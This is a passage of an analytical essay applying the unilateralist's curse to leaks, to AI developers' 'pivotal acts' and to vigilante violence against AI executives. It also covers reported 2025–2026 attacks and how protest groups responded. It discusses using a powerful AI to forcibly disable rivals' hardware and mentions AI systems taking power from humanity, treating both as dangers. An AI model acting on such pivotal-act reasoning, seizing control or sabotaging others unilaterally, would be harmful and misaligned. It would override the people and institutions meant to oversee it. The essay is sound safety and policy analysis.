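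So this list contains less evidence against the principle than it appears to. The same strict sorting also weakens the case for the principle, because the man who brought rabbits to Australia wouldn't clearly qualify as an example of the curse either.

### What can the historical record show?

Bostrom and colleagues reply that the record of independent action may look better than it is. People might remember the successes more readily than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. If we have forgotten most of the failures, our impression of the past is too favourable. But if the successes really were much larger, a few of them could outweigh many failures, and acting alone would have been worthwhile on balance. The record also omits what people decided not to do, including both disasters avoided and discoveries that someone was too frightened to publish.

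Even if independent action did more good than harm, the curse could still have affected decisions. Past scholars were perhaps far too deferential, so a tendency to act too often brought them closer to acting as often as they should have. The working paper also offers luck as an explanation, which the article drops. A gambler can bet irrationally and win. It would be surprising if humanity had kept winning so many separate bets, but they may have amounted to one large bet on science and innovation, which happened to succeed.

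If our predecessors were lucky, we should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, we should adopt it only where that deference has gone. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that it has largely gone in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first. Hornbein's list of pressures suggests that it survives in many other places, and a scientist who depends on senior colleagues for grants may face pressure to defer to them as well as rewards for originality.

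Readers debating Hornbein's essay on LessWrong also replied that acting alone may have been good until recently and then suddenly stopped being so. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas a future invention might end human history. Another answered that people in every age could have said this about their own technology.

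That answer is a fair warning against panic, but it can't settle the matter. No one could look back on an invention that had killed everybody, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence about the risk from technologies that earlier generations didn't have. But the change in technology strengthens the case for restraint over engineered pathogens much more than over whistleblowing. A leak of government papers is irreversible, but the United States could survive even the worst consequences that Durbrow described.

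### Deferring without ceasing to think

A norm of restraint can also make the opinions it relies on less independent. A majority of five actors who judge independently will approve an initiative worth −1 only 3.1% of the time. If two of them adopt the opinion of a third, those three always form a majority, and the group approves the initiative 15.9% of the time, as often as one person deciding alone would.

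A comment on Hornbein's essay describes an extreme version, in which 90% of a population get their opinion on some topic from the same guru. By a crude count, the guru's view would be the cooperative one and any departure from it unilateral, even if the other 10% followed many different teachers and all agreed that he was wrong. Their agreement might be better evidence than the majority's. The comment mentions a supporting finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that when forecasters who usually disagree come to agree, one should be even more confident than they are.

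The commenter's advice to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" closely resembles Bostrom and colleagues' slogan about complying in action and defying in thought. It is good advice but hard to follow. A group can find out whether it is mistaken only if somebody argues seriously that it is, and people worried about rash action may treat that person as a danger. The separation between thought and action fails entirely when speaking is itself the action, as it was for Ellsberg. For most subjects, though, an argument has little effect until other people accept it, so the norm seldom needs to cover speech.

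### What a colleague's silence means

An actor who can't consult anyone may treat others' inaction as evidence against an initiative, as the scientists in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* do. This assumes that someone with a favourable impression of the initiative would have acted.

Kingsbury (2023), in *The Man Who Leaked the Pentagon Papers Is Scared*, asked Ellsberg why so few officials do what he did. Ellsberg answered that many colleagues of whistleblowers know about the same things and also consider them wrong, but keep quiet. He said they fear for their jobs, their careers and the security clearances that both depend on, and that being trusted with secrets becomes part of who they are.

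A large group's silence is still informative when fear is moderate, but it is nearly worthless as evidence when fear is severe. In the example of the 15 scientists, whose impressions are correct 75% of the time, the silence of 14 fearless colleagues easily outweighs one scientist's favourable impression. If fear stops half of those with favourable impressions from publishing, the chance that publication would be good is still only 2.6%, so she should stay silent too. But if only one in ten would dare to publish, the chance is 59%, and she should trust her own impression. The chance reaches 50% when about one in seven would publish.

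Complicity can reverse the inference drawn from officials' silence. Suppose officials keep quiet 99% of the time when a document incriminates them and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Their silence is then slight evidence that the document is incriminating, and so perhaps that the public ought to see it. Ellsberg had been in this position himself. In interviews that Kobrick reprints, he said he had helped write some of the government's lies and had not exposed them.

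Still, this account comes from someone with an interest in believing that his colleagues secretly agreed with him, and those who shared his view of the war did not necessarily favour the leak. Gelb disliked the war by then but opposed publication, so his silence did express disagreement with the leak. Anyone eager to act, including a person planning violence, can tell himself that the others are merely afraid. It is safer to look for evidence of what they think, through an anonymous ballot or private conversations with retired people, who have less to lose. If they object too, fear is a poor explanation for the others' silence.

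### Recognising too much or too little independence

The most direct test looks at initiatives that someone undertook although most informed colleagues opposed them. If these turned out badly on average, the field has too much independent action, and if they turned out well, it has too little. Initiatives that everyone favoured or everyone rejected don't help, because a norm of restraint wouldn't have changed them. The average should reflect the size of each gain or loss, so the test is unreliable where the main danger is a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

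Withheld information is harder to assess, but some of it comes out later. Ellsberg told Kingsbury that, according to expert testimony to Congress in 1971, only 5% of classified information met the criteria for secrecy when officials classified it, and only 0.5% still did after a few years. If that was roughly right, American officials were withholding far too much, and a norm that made them more reluctant to disclose information would have been a mistake. That would not mean they should have disclosed the remaining 5%.

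Incentives are easier to observe than outcomes. An observer can check how a workplace treats people who dissent and people who act first, and whether anonymous surveys find opinions that nobody voices in meetings. The same workplace may reward one kind of independent action and punish another. A virologist might win a prize for being the first to publish a dangerous method and lose her job for reporting a colleague's careless handling of the virus. Her laboratory would then have too much independent publishing and too little independent reporting, and a general instruction to conform would help with only the excess publishing.

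## Does the curse count against a pivotal act?

A pivotal act would be independent action on a far larger scale than Ellsberg's release of documents. One developer would use a powerful AI to prevent everyone else from causing a catastrophe with theirs, and the rest of the world might have no way to reverse the act.

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI. He defined it broadly, as an act that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers mostly used the term for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improve its chances. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post about the definition, warns that people are tempted to stretch the term, which most of them picked up from context.

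Yudkowsky wanted the term "pivotal act" to exclude modest improvements. He compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superhuman AI that is good for humanity and a black ace is one that destroys it. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, whereas raising it from 10% to 90% would be pivotal.

A pivotal act in this sense does not have to coerce anyone. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs simulations of them at ten thousand times normal speed, which gives them decades or centuries to work on AI safety while little time passes outside. But most of the debate is about acts that forcibly stop other developers.

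The best-known example of a pivotal act is to "melt all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI systems, using swarms of microscopic machines. Yudkowsky does not propose doing this. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and thinks that machines hunting for chips all over the Earth would be needlessly hard to control. He uses it as a stand-in because the public would find every pivotal act he knows of unacceptable, and he can honestly say he doesn't advocate this one. He has said he knows of an easier act, but he didn't describe it. This makes it hard for others to check his judgement, and such a check is the first thing the principle of conformity recommends.

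### The argument for one

Yudkowsky's argument, which he published in 2022, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some developer will eventually be able to build an AI that could kill everyone, and controlling such an AI will be extremely difficult.
2. Within a few years, several other developers will be able to build one too, including careless ones.
3. If the leading developers all refrain, they only delay this, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops worldwide.
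4. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the other developers.
5. So if a developer manages to build a powerful AI that it can control, it must use that AI to stop the others.

The argument relies on the same selection effect as the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky imagines that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. Suppose all six are naive actors whose errors follow the earlier model, and building the AI is worth −1. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 64.5%, compared with 15.9% if only one of them could. If the curse is a reason against pivotal acts, it is therefore also a reason to worry about what happens without one.

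But the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the other steps are right, somebody has to stop the careless developers, but it needn't be the first developer to build a powerful AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this point in 2022. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it has an AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes. The company could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

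### Does it fit the model?

Some features of a pivotal act fit the model well. Several developers might become able to perform one at about the same time. Each would have to judge privately whether its AI was under control and how the world would react, and a mistake could be permanent. Armstrong writes that theory becomes more important as past experience becomes less useful, and nobody has any experience of pivotal acts.

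The number of actors is less clear. If one developer is years ahead of the rest, nobody else can act, so there is no group whose most optimistic member would be the one to act. The developer may still misjudge the act, but the curse gives it no extra reason to think its estimate is too high. However, the group may be larger than it looks. Other companies may have been able to keep up but stopped because they thought the technology too dangerous. Staying out counts as a judgement, as it does for the countries that never built aircraft for geoengineering. Several people inside the leading company might also be able to direct its AI on their own.

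The model also assumes that an initiative's value doesn't depend on who undertakes it. This is only partly true of a pivotal act, since a developer that controls its AI would do far better than one that wrongly believes it does. Suppose two rivals decide against a pivotal act. If they held back because they couldn't control their own systems, their decision is little evidence about whether a third developer with a more controllable system should go ahead. But if they held back because they thought destroying other countries' computers would start a war, their judgement applies to the third developer too.

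A developer's motives may not fit the model either. Whoever stopped all the other developers would gain enormous power and perhaps enormous profits. A company could sincerely want to save the world and still overestimate the value of a plan that left it in charge.

### Critch's objections

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch accepts that humanity may need to change direction drastically to be safe from AI. But he objects, as he did in an earlier essay, to having a single institution bring this about with a single act. He thinks even planning to do so is harmful.

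If a laboratory intended to destroy everyone else's chips, its rivals would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and they would become more desperate to perform their own version of the act first. The laboratory would also need staff who were willing to cross national borders and break into other companies' property. Outsiders would be reluctant to cooperate with such people, and the head of the laboratory would have to wonder whether one of them might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against him. As the laboratory grew, its members might come to distrust colleagues who sounded too conventional. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop them.

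Critch also cares about who holds the power to intervene. He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones to do it.

To see which of these objections come from the curse, we can ask whether each would still apply if the developer could perfectly predict the consequences of its act.

| Objection | With perfect prediction | Relation to the curse |
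|---|---|---|
| The act might be a terrible mistake | Disappears | A version of the curse, if several developers could act |
| Rivals will race to act first | Remains | Separate, but makes the curse worse |
| Nobody will trust the laboratory | Remains | Separate, but makes the curse harder to lift |
| A company shouldn't have this power | Remains | Separate |

The laboratory's plan would lead rivals to race, so the damage would start long before any pivotal act. If the laboratory lowered its estimate of the act's value, that would not help unless the rivals knew about the change and believed it. Racing would also strengthen the curse, because more developers would become able to act and would have less time to check their judgements.

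The best remedy for the curse is to share information, but competitors who distrust each other and fear an attack are unlikely to say how well they can control their systems or what they would do with them.

The objection about power doesn't depend on how well anyone judges the act. It would apply even to a wise developer with no competitors, whereas the curse wouldn't.

### Spreading the work among institutions

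Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions together bring about the same change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become much more secure and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running an out-of-control AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the devices, built them and installed them in different places.

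Critch admits that the process would require solving many difficult coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will succeed. But he thinks it would be less alarming to everyone else, and safer because the change would happen in stages. Working in stages also gives participants a chance to notice a mistake and stop.

In terms of the model, Critch would replace a group in which anyone can act with one in which many must agree, much like the hierarchy described by Sah and Stiglitz. If every participant is essential, any one of them can block the process, and the spoiler case replaces the ordinary curse. Critch's process therefore protects well against harmful intervention but poorly against failure to intervene.

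Spreading out the construction of the system might also leave the problem of unilateral action unsolved once the devices were in place, because it doesn't settle who should be able to use them. A commenter on Critch's essay asks what would happen if a system in the United States detected a dangerous AI in China or Russia, or raised a false alarm. If any one operator could fire the devices, the most easily alarmed would decide for everyone, but if all of them had to agree, the least alarmed could prevent a necessary response.

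Yudkowsky replied below Critch's essay that the shared version sounds gentler only because Critch left out the details. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch gave more detail.

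This is a good reply to the objection that pivotal acts are coercive. A country that refused to join would face much the same force from twenty states as from one laboratory. But it doesn't answer the objection from the curse. If twenty states examine a plan and most of them approve it, it is less likely to be a mistake than a plan favoured by a single laboratory, even if both involve the same force. Yudkowsky's demand for details also applies to the easier pivotal act that he hasn't described.

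He too has doubts about how a laboratory could get into a position to act. He doesn't expect the owners of any large AI company, or the governments of the countries they work in, to knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. In one discussion he found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. Another participant replied that much larger countries would be tempted to seize the AI, and that a small state that had just destroyed a lot of other people's property would be under tremendous pressure. So even a developer that judged the act correctly might lose control of what happened next.

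### "Whoever happens to be there"

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares defends pivotal acts against the charge that a small group shouldn't decide everyone's fate. He agrees that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since none exists, he argues, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever can do it, and institutions run by committee would probably do it badly.

Soares agrees that a small group shouldn't decide what the long-term future looks like. He wants the group to end the immediate danger and then pass the larger decisions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He compares a group that made its own values permanent to ancient Romans imposing theirs on all later generations. A developer that followed his advice would use its power to protect other people's ability to choose, and would make as few choices for them as possible.

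This is a serious answer to the objection about power, though it depends on the group giving up its power when the danger has passed. It does less to address the curse, because the developer that ends up performing a pivotal act is the one that thought best of the plan among those able to act, not just one that "happens to" be there. Handing over the larger decisions afterwards wouldn't help if the act itself had been a mistake.

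Soares partly answers this too, because he thinks anyone who managed to build a powerful AI safely would have to be unusually competent and sane. If so, the people able to act would make smaller errors than most, which would greatly weaken the curse. But controlling an AI takes different skills from predicting how nuclear powers will respond when someone disables their computers. Soares is also encouraged that nearly all the researchers he knows want to avoid imposing their own values on the future. That may be reassuring about their intentions, but people who agree on so much could easily share the same mistakes.

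### When holding back is the worse mistake

Another critic of Critch's proposal distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A project can be safer because it is less likely to cause a disaster itself, or because it makes a disaster from any source less likely. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators prevented many laboratories from using their own tests. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the critic argues that the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, if every careful developer renounces pivotal acts, their projects become less dangerous, but the world may not become safer, because a careless developer could still cause a catastrophe.

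The argument is that wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are not equally bad. To see how much this matters, suppose three developers could each perform a pivotal act that is, beforehand, equally likely to be good or bad. Each has an independent signal, 75% accurate, about whether the act would be good. If only one signal is favourable, it cancels out one of the two unfavourable signals, and the other leaves a 25% chance that the act is good.

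If both mistakes are equally bad, the developers should act only if the chance that the act is good is above 50%, so one favourable signal out of three isn't enough. If wrongly holding back is nine times as bad as wrongly acting, the threshold falls to 10%, because nine times 10% equals one times 90%. One favourable signal is then enough. With no favourable signals, the chance is only 3.6%, so nobody should act.

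The table compares the possible rules. A loss of 1 is the cost of wrongly acting.

| Rule | A bad act goes ahead | A good act fails | Average loss if both mistakes cost 1 | Average loss if wrongly holding back costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act on a favourable signal | 57.8% | 1.6% | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| A majority must be favourable | 15.6% | 15.6% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| All three must be favourable | 1.6% | 57.8% | 0.30 | 2.61 |
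| Act whatever the signals | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A majority vote is the best rule when the two mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly holding back is nine times as bad as wrongly acting, the best rule is to let any one developer act on a favourable signal, and a majority vote more than doubles the average loss. Bad acts still go ahead more than half the time under the best rule, but that risk is worth accepting to avoid missing a good one. The group no longer acts too often, so the unilateralist's curse does not arise in this case.

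*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* mentions a similar case, with three actors, signals that are 60% accurate, and the same 10% threshold. It concludes that an actor might be right to go ahead even if she thinks the initiative is probably harmful. (The post puts the chance that the initiative is good at about 23%. Bayes' rule gives 40%, but both are above the threshold.)

The developers can still go wrong if each looks only at her own evidence. A developer with an unfavourable signal would then think there was a 25% chance that the act was good, which is above 10%, so she would act. All three would reason the same way, so the group would act whatever the signals were. She can avoid this by considering the decisive case, in which the other two have held back because their signals were unfavourable too. The chance is then only 3.6%, which is too low to act. So the stakes can justify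 acting on a lone favourable signal, but not ignoring what the others think.

More generally, the best rule depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. These three developers should let any one of them act if wrongly holding back is between 3 and 27 times as bad as wrongly acting. They should require a majority if neither mistake is more than three times as bad as the other, and unanimity if wrongly acting is more than three times as bad as wrongly holding back. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar result for committees of any size, where the relative severity of the two mistakes determines how many members should have to approve.

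### Whose estimate of doom?

The number nine in the example depends on the risk of an AI catastrophe without a pivotal act. Suppose that this risk is d, that a good pivotal act would remove it completely, and that a bad one would cause the catastrophe. Wrongly holding back then adds d to the risk, and wrongly acting adds 1 − d, so the developers should act if the chance that the act is good is greater than 1 − d. A threshold of 10% therefore corresponds to a 90% risk of catastrophe without the act.

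On these assumptions, any one of the three should be free to act if the risk of catastrophe without the act is between 75% and about 96%. They should require a majority if the risk is between 25% and 75%, and unanimity if it is between about 4% and 25%. Developers who agreed about everything a pivotal act would do could still disagree about who may perform one, because they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was without it.

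These opinions are private judgements too. Suppose the three developers put the risk at 90%, 60% and 30%. The first concludes that anyone may act, and goes ahead if her signal is favourable. If the true risk is 60%, the average of their estimates, they should have required a majority. The developer most worried about AI has decided for all of them, so the curse now affects the choice of rule. Someone with no AI of her own could use the same kind of estimate to justify an attack on a laboratory.

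If she is more worried than the others because of an error, she should lower her estimate of the risk for the same reason she would lower her estimate of the act's value. She should lower it further if the others have heard her arguments and still disagree. There is less data on this question than on almost any other, so the highest estimate of the risk may be far too high.

However, she has two reasons not to simply adopt the developers' average. First, people who think AI is extremely dangerous may refuse to build it, so the average may leave out people who might favour a pivotal act because they put the risk of catastrophe high. Here self-selection could favour restraint, whereas Bostrom and colleagues worried that it would favour action. Second, developers earn money from building AI, which gives them all a reason to underestimate its dangers. Asking people outside the industry as well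 may help with both problems.

Asking more people can only reduce error so far if they have all read the same arguments. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* calculates how accurate a majority vote can be when voters' errors are correlated. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are as correlated as those measured between models from different families, a majority vote among infinitely many AI agents would still be wrong between about 4% and 18% of the time, depending on the correlation. These figures are for AI agents, but the errors of people who estimate the risk from AI may also be correlated, because many of them learn from one another.

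### Why the risk is high

The reason someone thinks a catastrophe is likely also matters. The example assumed that the pivotal act was equally likely to be good or bad before anyone looked at the signals. But if the risk is 90% because controlling a powerful AI is extremely difficult, a pivotal act that depends on controlling one will probably go wrong too.

So suppose the developers start by giving the act only a 10% chance of being good. If only one of three signals is favourable, that chance falls to 3.6%, below the 10% threshold. If two are favourable, it rises to 25%. They should therefore again require a majority, even though the risk of catastrophe without the act is still 90%.

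The case for letting any one developer act is much stronger if the risk is high for some other reason, for example because somebody has found a reliable way to control AI but careless competitors won't use it. Yudkowsky's argument concerns this situation, since it begins with a developer that has succeeded. But a developer can be wrong about having succeeded, and Yudkowsky stresses that nobody will get a second try. If several developers think they have solved the problem, the most confident one is the most likely to act, and its confidence may be mistaken.

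Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a pivotal act is needed at all (*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, 2022). He shares much of Yudkowsky's concern, and thinks that AI systems could well take power from humanity permanently and that persuading the world not to build them would be very hard. But he argues that AI systems that do what people want could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, none of which has to be pivotal. They could speed up safety research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and use up opportunities that an uncontrolled AI might otherwise exploit to grow rapidly.

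In the calculation above, d should be the risk that remains if nobody performs a pivotal act but people do everything else they reasonably can. If Christiano is right, d is lower than Yudkowsky thinks, and a mistaken decision to hold back does less harm. Holding back also leaves time to change one's mind, as long as the danger grows gradually.

Christiano also thinks a pivotal act would be more harmful than its defenders suppose. A laboratory strong enough to control the world's supply of powerful computers could also impose a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He expects them to respond strongly, and thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over in secret. In his view, someone who preferred this route to ordinary political influence would need extreme confidence about how governments work. A developer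 should doubt such confidence because of the curse, since the developer most willing to act will probably be the one that takes governments least seriously.

### Who is the unilateralist?

Building a powerful AI, treated so far as the background to a pivotal act, can also be seen as a unilateral initiative. One developer can take this step for everyone, many people think it is too dangerous, and it may be irreversible. On this view, the developer that builds the AI is the first unilateralist, and the one that stops it is responding.

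People who think AI will do more good than harm would instead say that the developer that stops the others is blocking a beneficial technology because it alone is pessimistic enough to do so. They might add that AI development continues mainly because most of the people who could stop it expect its benefits to exceed its risks. On that view, an ordinary disagreement about facts and values is enough to explain why development continues, without appealing to the curse.

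The principle of conformity covers spoiling an initiative as well as undertaking one, so it applies under either description. A developer should be less willing to act alone, whether it would spoil everyone else's restraint by building a dangerous AI or spoil everyone else's projects by performing a pivotal act.

A developer planning a pivotal act with AI would be in both positions. It would first have to build the kind of system it thinks others can't be trusted with, and then decide to use it against them, and it could err at either step. If it hopes to stop its rivals because no company should rely on its own judgement that a powerful AI is safe, it needs to explain why it may rely on its own.

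Developers of powerful AI usually explain their work by saying that others will build it anyway. This may be true, but every developer can say it, and the danger each takes for granted comes from the others. Suppose each of ten developers would add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. Each might think 2% acceptable compared with what the other nine are doing, but together they create a risk of about 18%. The least worried developers are likely to start, and more worried ones then treat that work as part of the existing risk when they judge their own.

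If all developers followed the principle of conformity, they would build a dangerous AI only when the group agreed, and there would usually be no careless rival for a pivotal act to stop. The case for a unilateral pivotal act therefore arises mainly when someone has refused to comply or is about to. The principle is least helpful in these cases because it assumes that everyone complies. It gives a developer good reason to doubt its own judgement about a rival, but it doesn't require the developer to let that rival destroy the world.

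### Slowing down together

Yudkowsky and Soares now hope for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI instead of a pivotal act. They called for a halt in a 2025 book, and MIRI campaigns for a treaty to bring one about. This doesn't mean the curse persuaded them. One defender of pivotal acts dropped the plan to simulate researchers' brains for a different reason, saying that controlling a powerful AI now looks too difficult to rely on. In the example, that difficulty lowers the chance that the act would be good, which can rule out a pivotal act even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely without one.

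The 2026 calls for AI developers to jointly pace their work stop short of a halt. Joint pacing would also address a problem that individual remedies for the curse can't solve. A developer that lowers its estimate of its own project's value may slow down, but its competitors can still overtake it. If they slow down together, none loses its place, and they gain time to test their systems and compare their estimates of the danger.

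These calls are some evidence that developers feel trapped in a race. A company that is worried about the risk but afraid of falling behind should want limits that bind everyone, while one that thinks the risk is worth taking should not want them. The evidence is weak, because a company gives up little by calling for a common pace, and a company in the lead may benefit if its rivals must also slow down. Accepting outside inspection or limits on its own next system would be stronger evidence of a company's concern.

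Joint pacing doesn't remove the curse entirely. If every company must agree before the group slows down, the least worried one can block the agreement. If the others slow down without it, it can carry on alone. An agreement among today's leading companies wouldn't stop developers that caught up later, which is why Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that restraint by the leaders only delays the danger. A treaty could cover more developers, but states would have to enforce it against those that refused to join, so Yudkowsky's questions to Critch about coercion would apply to his own proposal too.

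Someone could still support such agreements and keep a pivotal act in reserve in case they fail. The defender of pivotal acts who changed course asked how anybody would know that they had failed, since it would probably be too late by the time anyone was certain. Each developer would have to judge the moment for itself, and the first to give up on the agreement would decide for the rest. Developers could make this less likely by settling what would count as failure and who would declare it before any of them has an AI capable of a pivotal act.

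## Does the curse restrain individual violence?

Only a developer with a powerful AI could perform a pivotal act, but almost anyone could attack the people who build AI. Someone who believes that these people are about to cause a catastrophe, and that the authorities won't stop them, may infer that he has a private right to use force or sabotage against them. The principle of conformity looks like a natural reply to this vigilante reasoning, since the vigilante acts alone on his own estimate of what is good for everyone.

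### The argument for force

Most people think a bystander may use force to stop a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, if nothing gentler would work. If a few executives and researchers were about to cause human extinction, far more lives would be at stake, so anyone who accepts the first case but rejects force in the second needs to explain why it would be wrong.

The people who ask this in public are mostly critics of the warnings about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gathered examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). João Camargo told another writer that if AI leaders will probably bring about extinction, killing them is clearly justified, so people who reject violence can't really believe what they say. Trey Goff told advocates to have the courage of their convictions or keep quiet.

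This doesn't show that the warnings are false. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a danger can be real even if somebody might cite it to justify violence. But the critics' question about consistency is fair. Anyone who accepts the bystander's right to act should be able to explain why AI is different.

Yudkowsky's main answer is that stopping the gunman saves the crowd, whereas attacking a developer would save nobody. He writes that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the lab, the company would replace him. If one AI company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had wanted. Removing 5% of AI research wouldn't reduce the deaths by 5%, because in his view everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks only a worldwide ban could prevent this, and only states can enforce one.

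One commenter on the essay suggests that an attacker might instead aim to frighten other developers into slowing down. There is little sign of this happening. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that executives have been reconsidering their personal security and how they talk about their products, but neither change would slow the research.

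The bystander can also see the gun, whereas the vigilante has to judge that AI will cause extinction, that his attack would prevent it, that no lawful action would, and that the side effects wouldn't be worse. If the four judgments were independent and he were 80% sure of each, he should be only 41% sure that all of them are right.

A vigilante's opponents can use the same reasoning he does. According to Mowshowitz, some supporters of faster AI development have called for violence against people who oppose it, arguing that AI could cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If a private estimate of the lives at stake were enough to justify force, it would justify force by both sides.

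### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, writes that Kirchner had cofounded Stop AI, a group that protests against AI companies. He disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of its leaders during a dispute in which he had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He was still missing the following April.

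On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to an outside gate but injured no one. Federal prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) that Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, had travelled from Texas to kill Altman, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill anyone inside. They say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors.

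California prosecutors charged him with offences including two counts of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal charges concern property damage and an unregistered weapon. Ellis and colleagues report that he pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged in July, when a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. At that point no court had decided whether the allegations were true.

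If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive. The federal complaint quotes him on "our impending extinction". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay from his blog that blames "a few insecure men at the top" for the decision to build AI and asks whether everyone else should let it happen. The essay's reasoning is close to the argument about the gunman.

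Other incidents are harder to connect with such fears. Two days after the attack, police arrested two people for firing a gun near Altman's home, but OpenAI said this had nothing to do with him. Ellis and colleagues describe a job applicant who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees over a supposed theft, which sounds like a personal grievance. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence, though by July Ellis and colleagues were describing a surge in threats.

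Future violence may have many causes besides fear of extinction. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's centre on terrorism, argues that AI is creating conditions that have historically preceded political violence, including upheaval in the labour market. Mowshowitz predicts that most violence over AI in the next several years will have nothing to do with existential risk. The unilateralist's curse concerns people trying to serve the common good, so it hardly applies to someone taking revenge for a lost job.

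### How the protest groups responded

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that everyone, including Altman, deserves to be safe and that violence is contrary to everything the group stands for. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI also called the attacks "morally wrong". The suspect had joined PauseAI's public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group says that none explicitly called for violence, that its moderators warned him about an ambiguous one, and that he never had a role in the organisation.

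Stop AI said it had always been nonviolent and had removed both of its founders, including Kirchner, in 2025. By its account, Moreno-Gama once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, got a firm yes, and stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising now mattered even more because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

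Two leading figures at MIRI responded as individuals. Yudkowsky argued that unlawful violence wouldn't work and would harm the cause. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares wrote, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

The unilateralist's curse does not appear in PauseAI's statement, Yudkowsky's essay or the remarks from Stop AI that Goldman quotes. Of these, PauseAI's statement comes closest to the idea when it warns of "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with no one to urge restraint. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo* comes closer, saying that people who think their own case is an exception to the taboo are nearly always wrong.

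There may be a good reason to leave the curse out of such statements. Telling a would-be attacker that he has probably misjudged the benefits might suggest that an attack would be fine if he had judged them correctly. Mowshowitz describes critics who drew this conclusion when advocates called violence ineffective without calling it immoral. He thinks advocates focus on ineffectiveness only because almost everyone already agrees that violence is immoral.

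### When everyone who hears an argument can act on it

The groups in the earlier calculations had five or ten members, but a public argument may reach thousands or millions of people. Anyone who hears that developers are about to cause extinction could decide to attack them, so the number of potential actors is roughly the size of the audience.

Suppose an attack would be very harmful, with a value of −3, and that everyone who considers it estimates that value with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. Each person then has only a 0.135% chance of wrongly judging the attack worthwhile. The chance that at least one person does so is 1.3% among ten people and about 74% among 1,000.

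| People who consider the act | V = −3 | V = −4 | V = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 74.1% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 27.1% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 95.8% | 2.8% |

Better judgement reduces the risk, but a growing audience can easily cancel the improvement. Halving each person's error rate would cut the risk among 1,000 people from 74% to 49%, but doubling the audience would bring it back to 74%. To keep the risk at 5% among a million people, each person's chance of making the mistake would have to be about one in 19.5 million.

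Shared errors lower the risk, but not by enough. If half the variance in people's errors came from a common source, such as the argument they had all read, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people favoured the attack would be about 17%, still more than a hundred times the chance for a single person.

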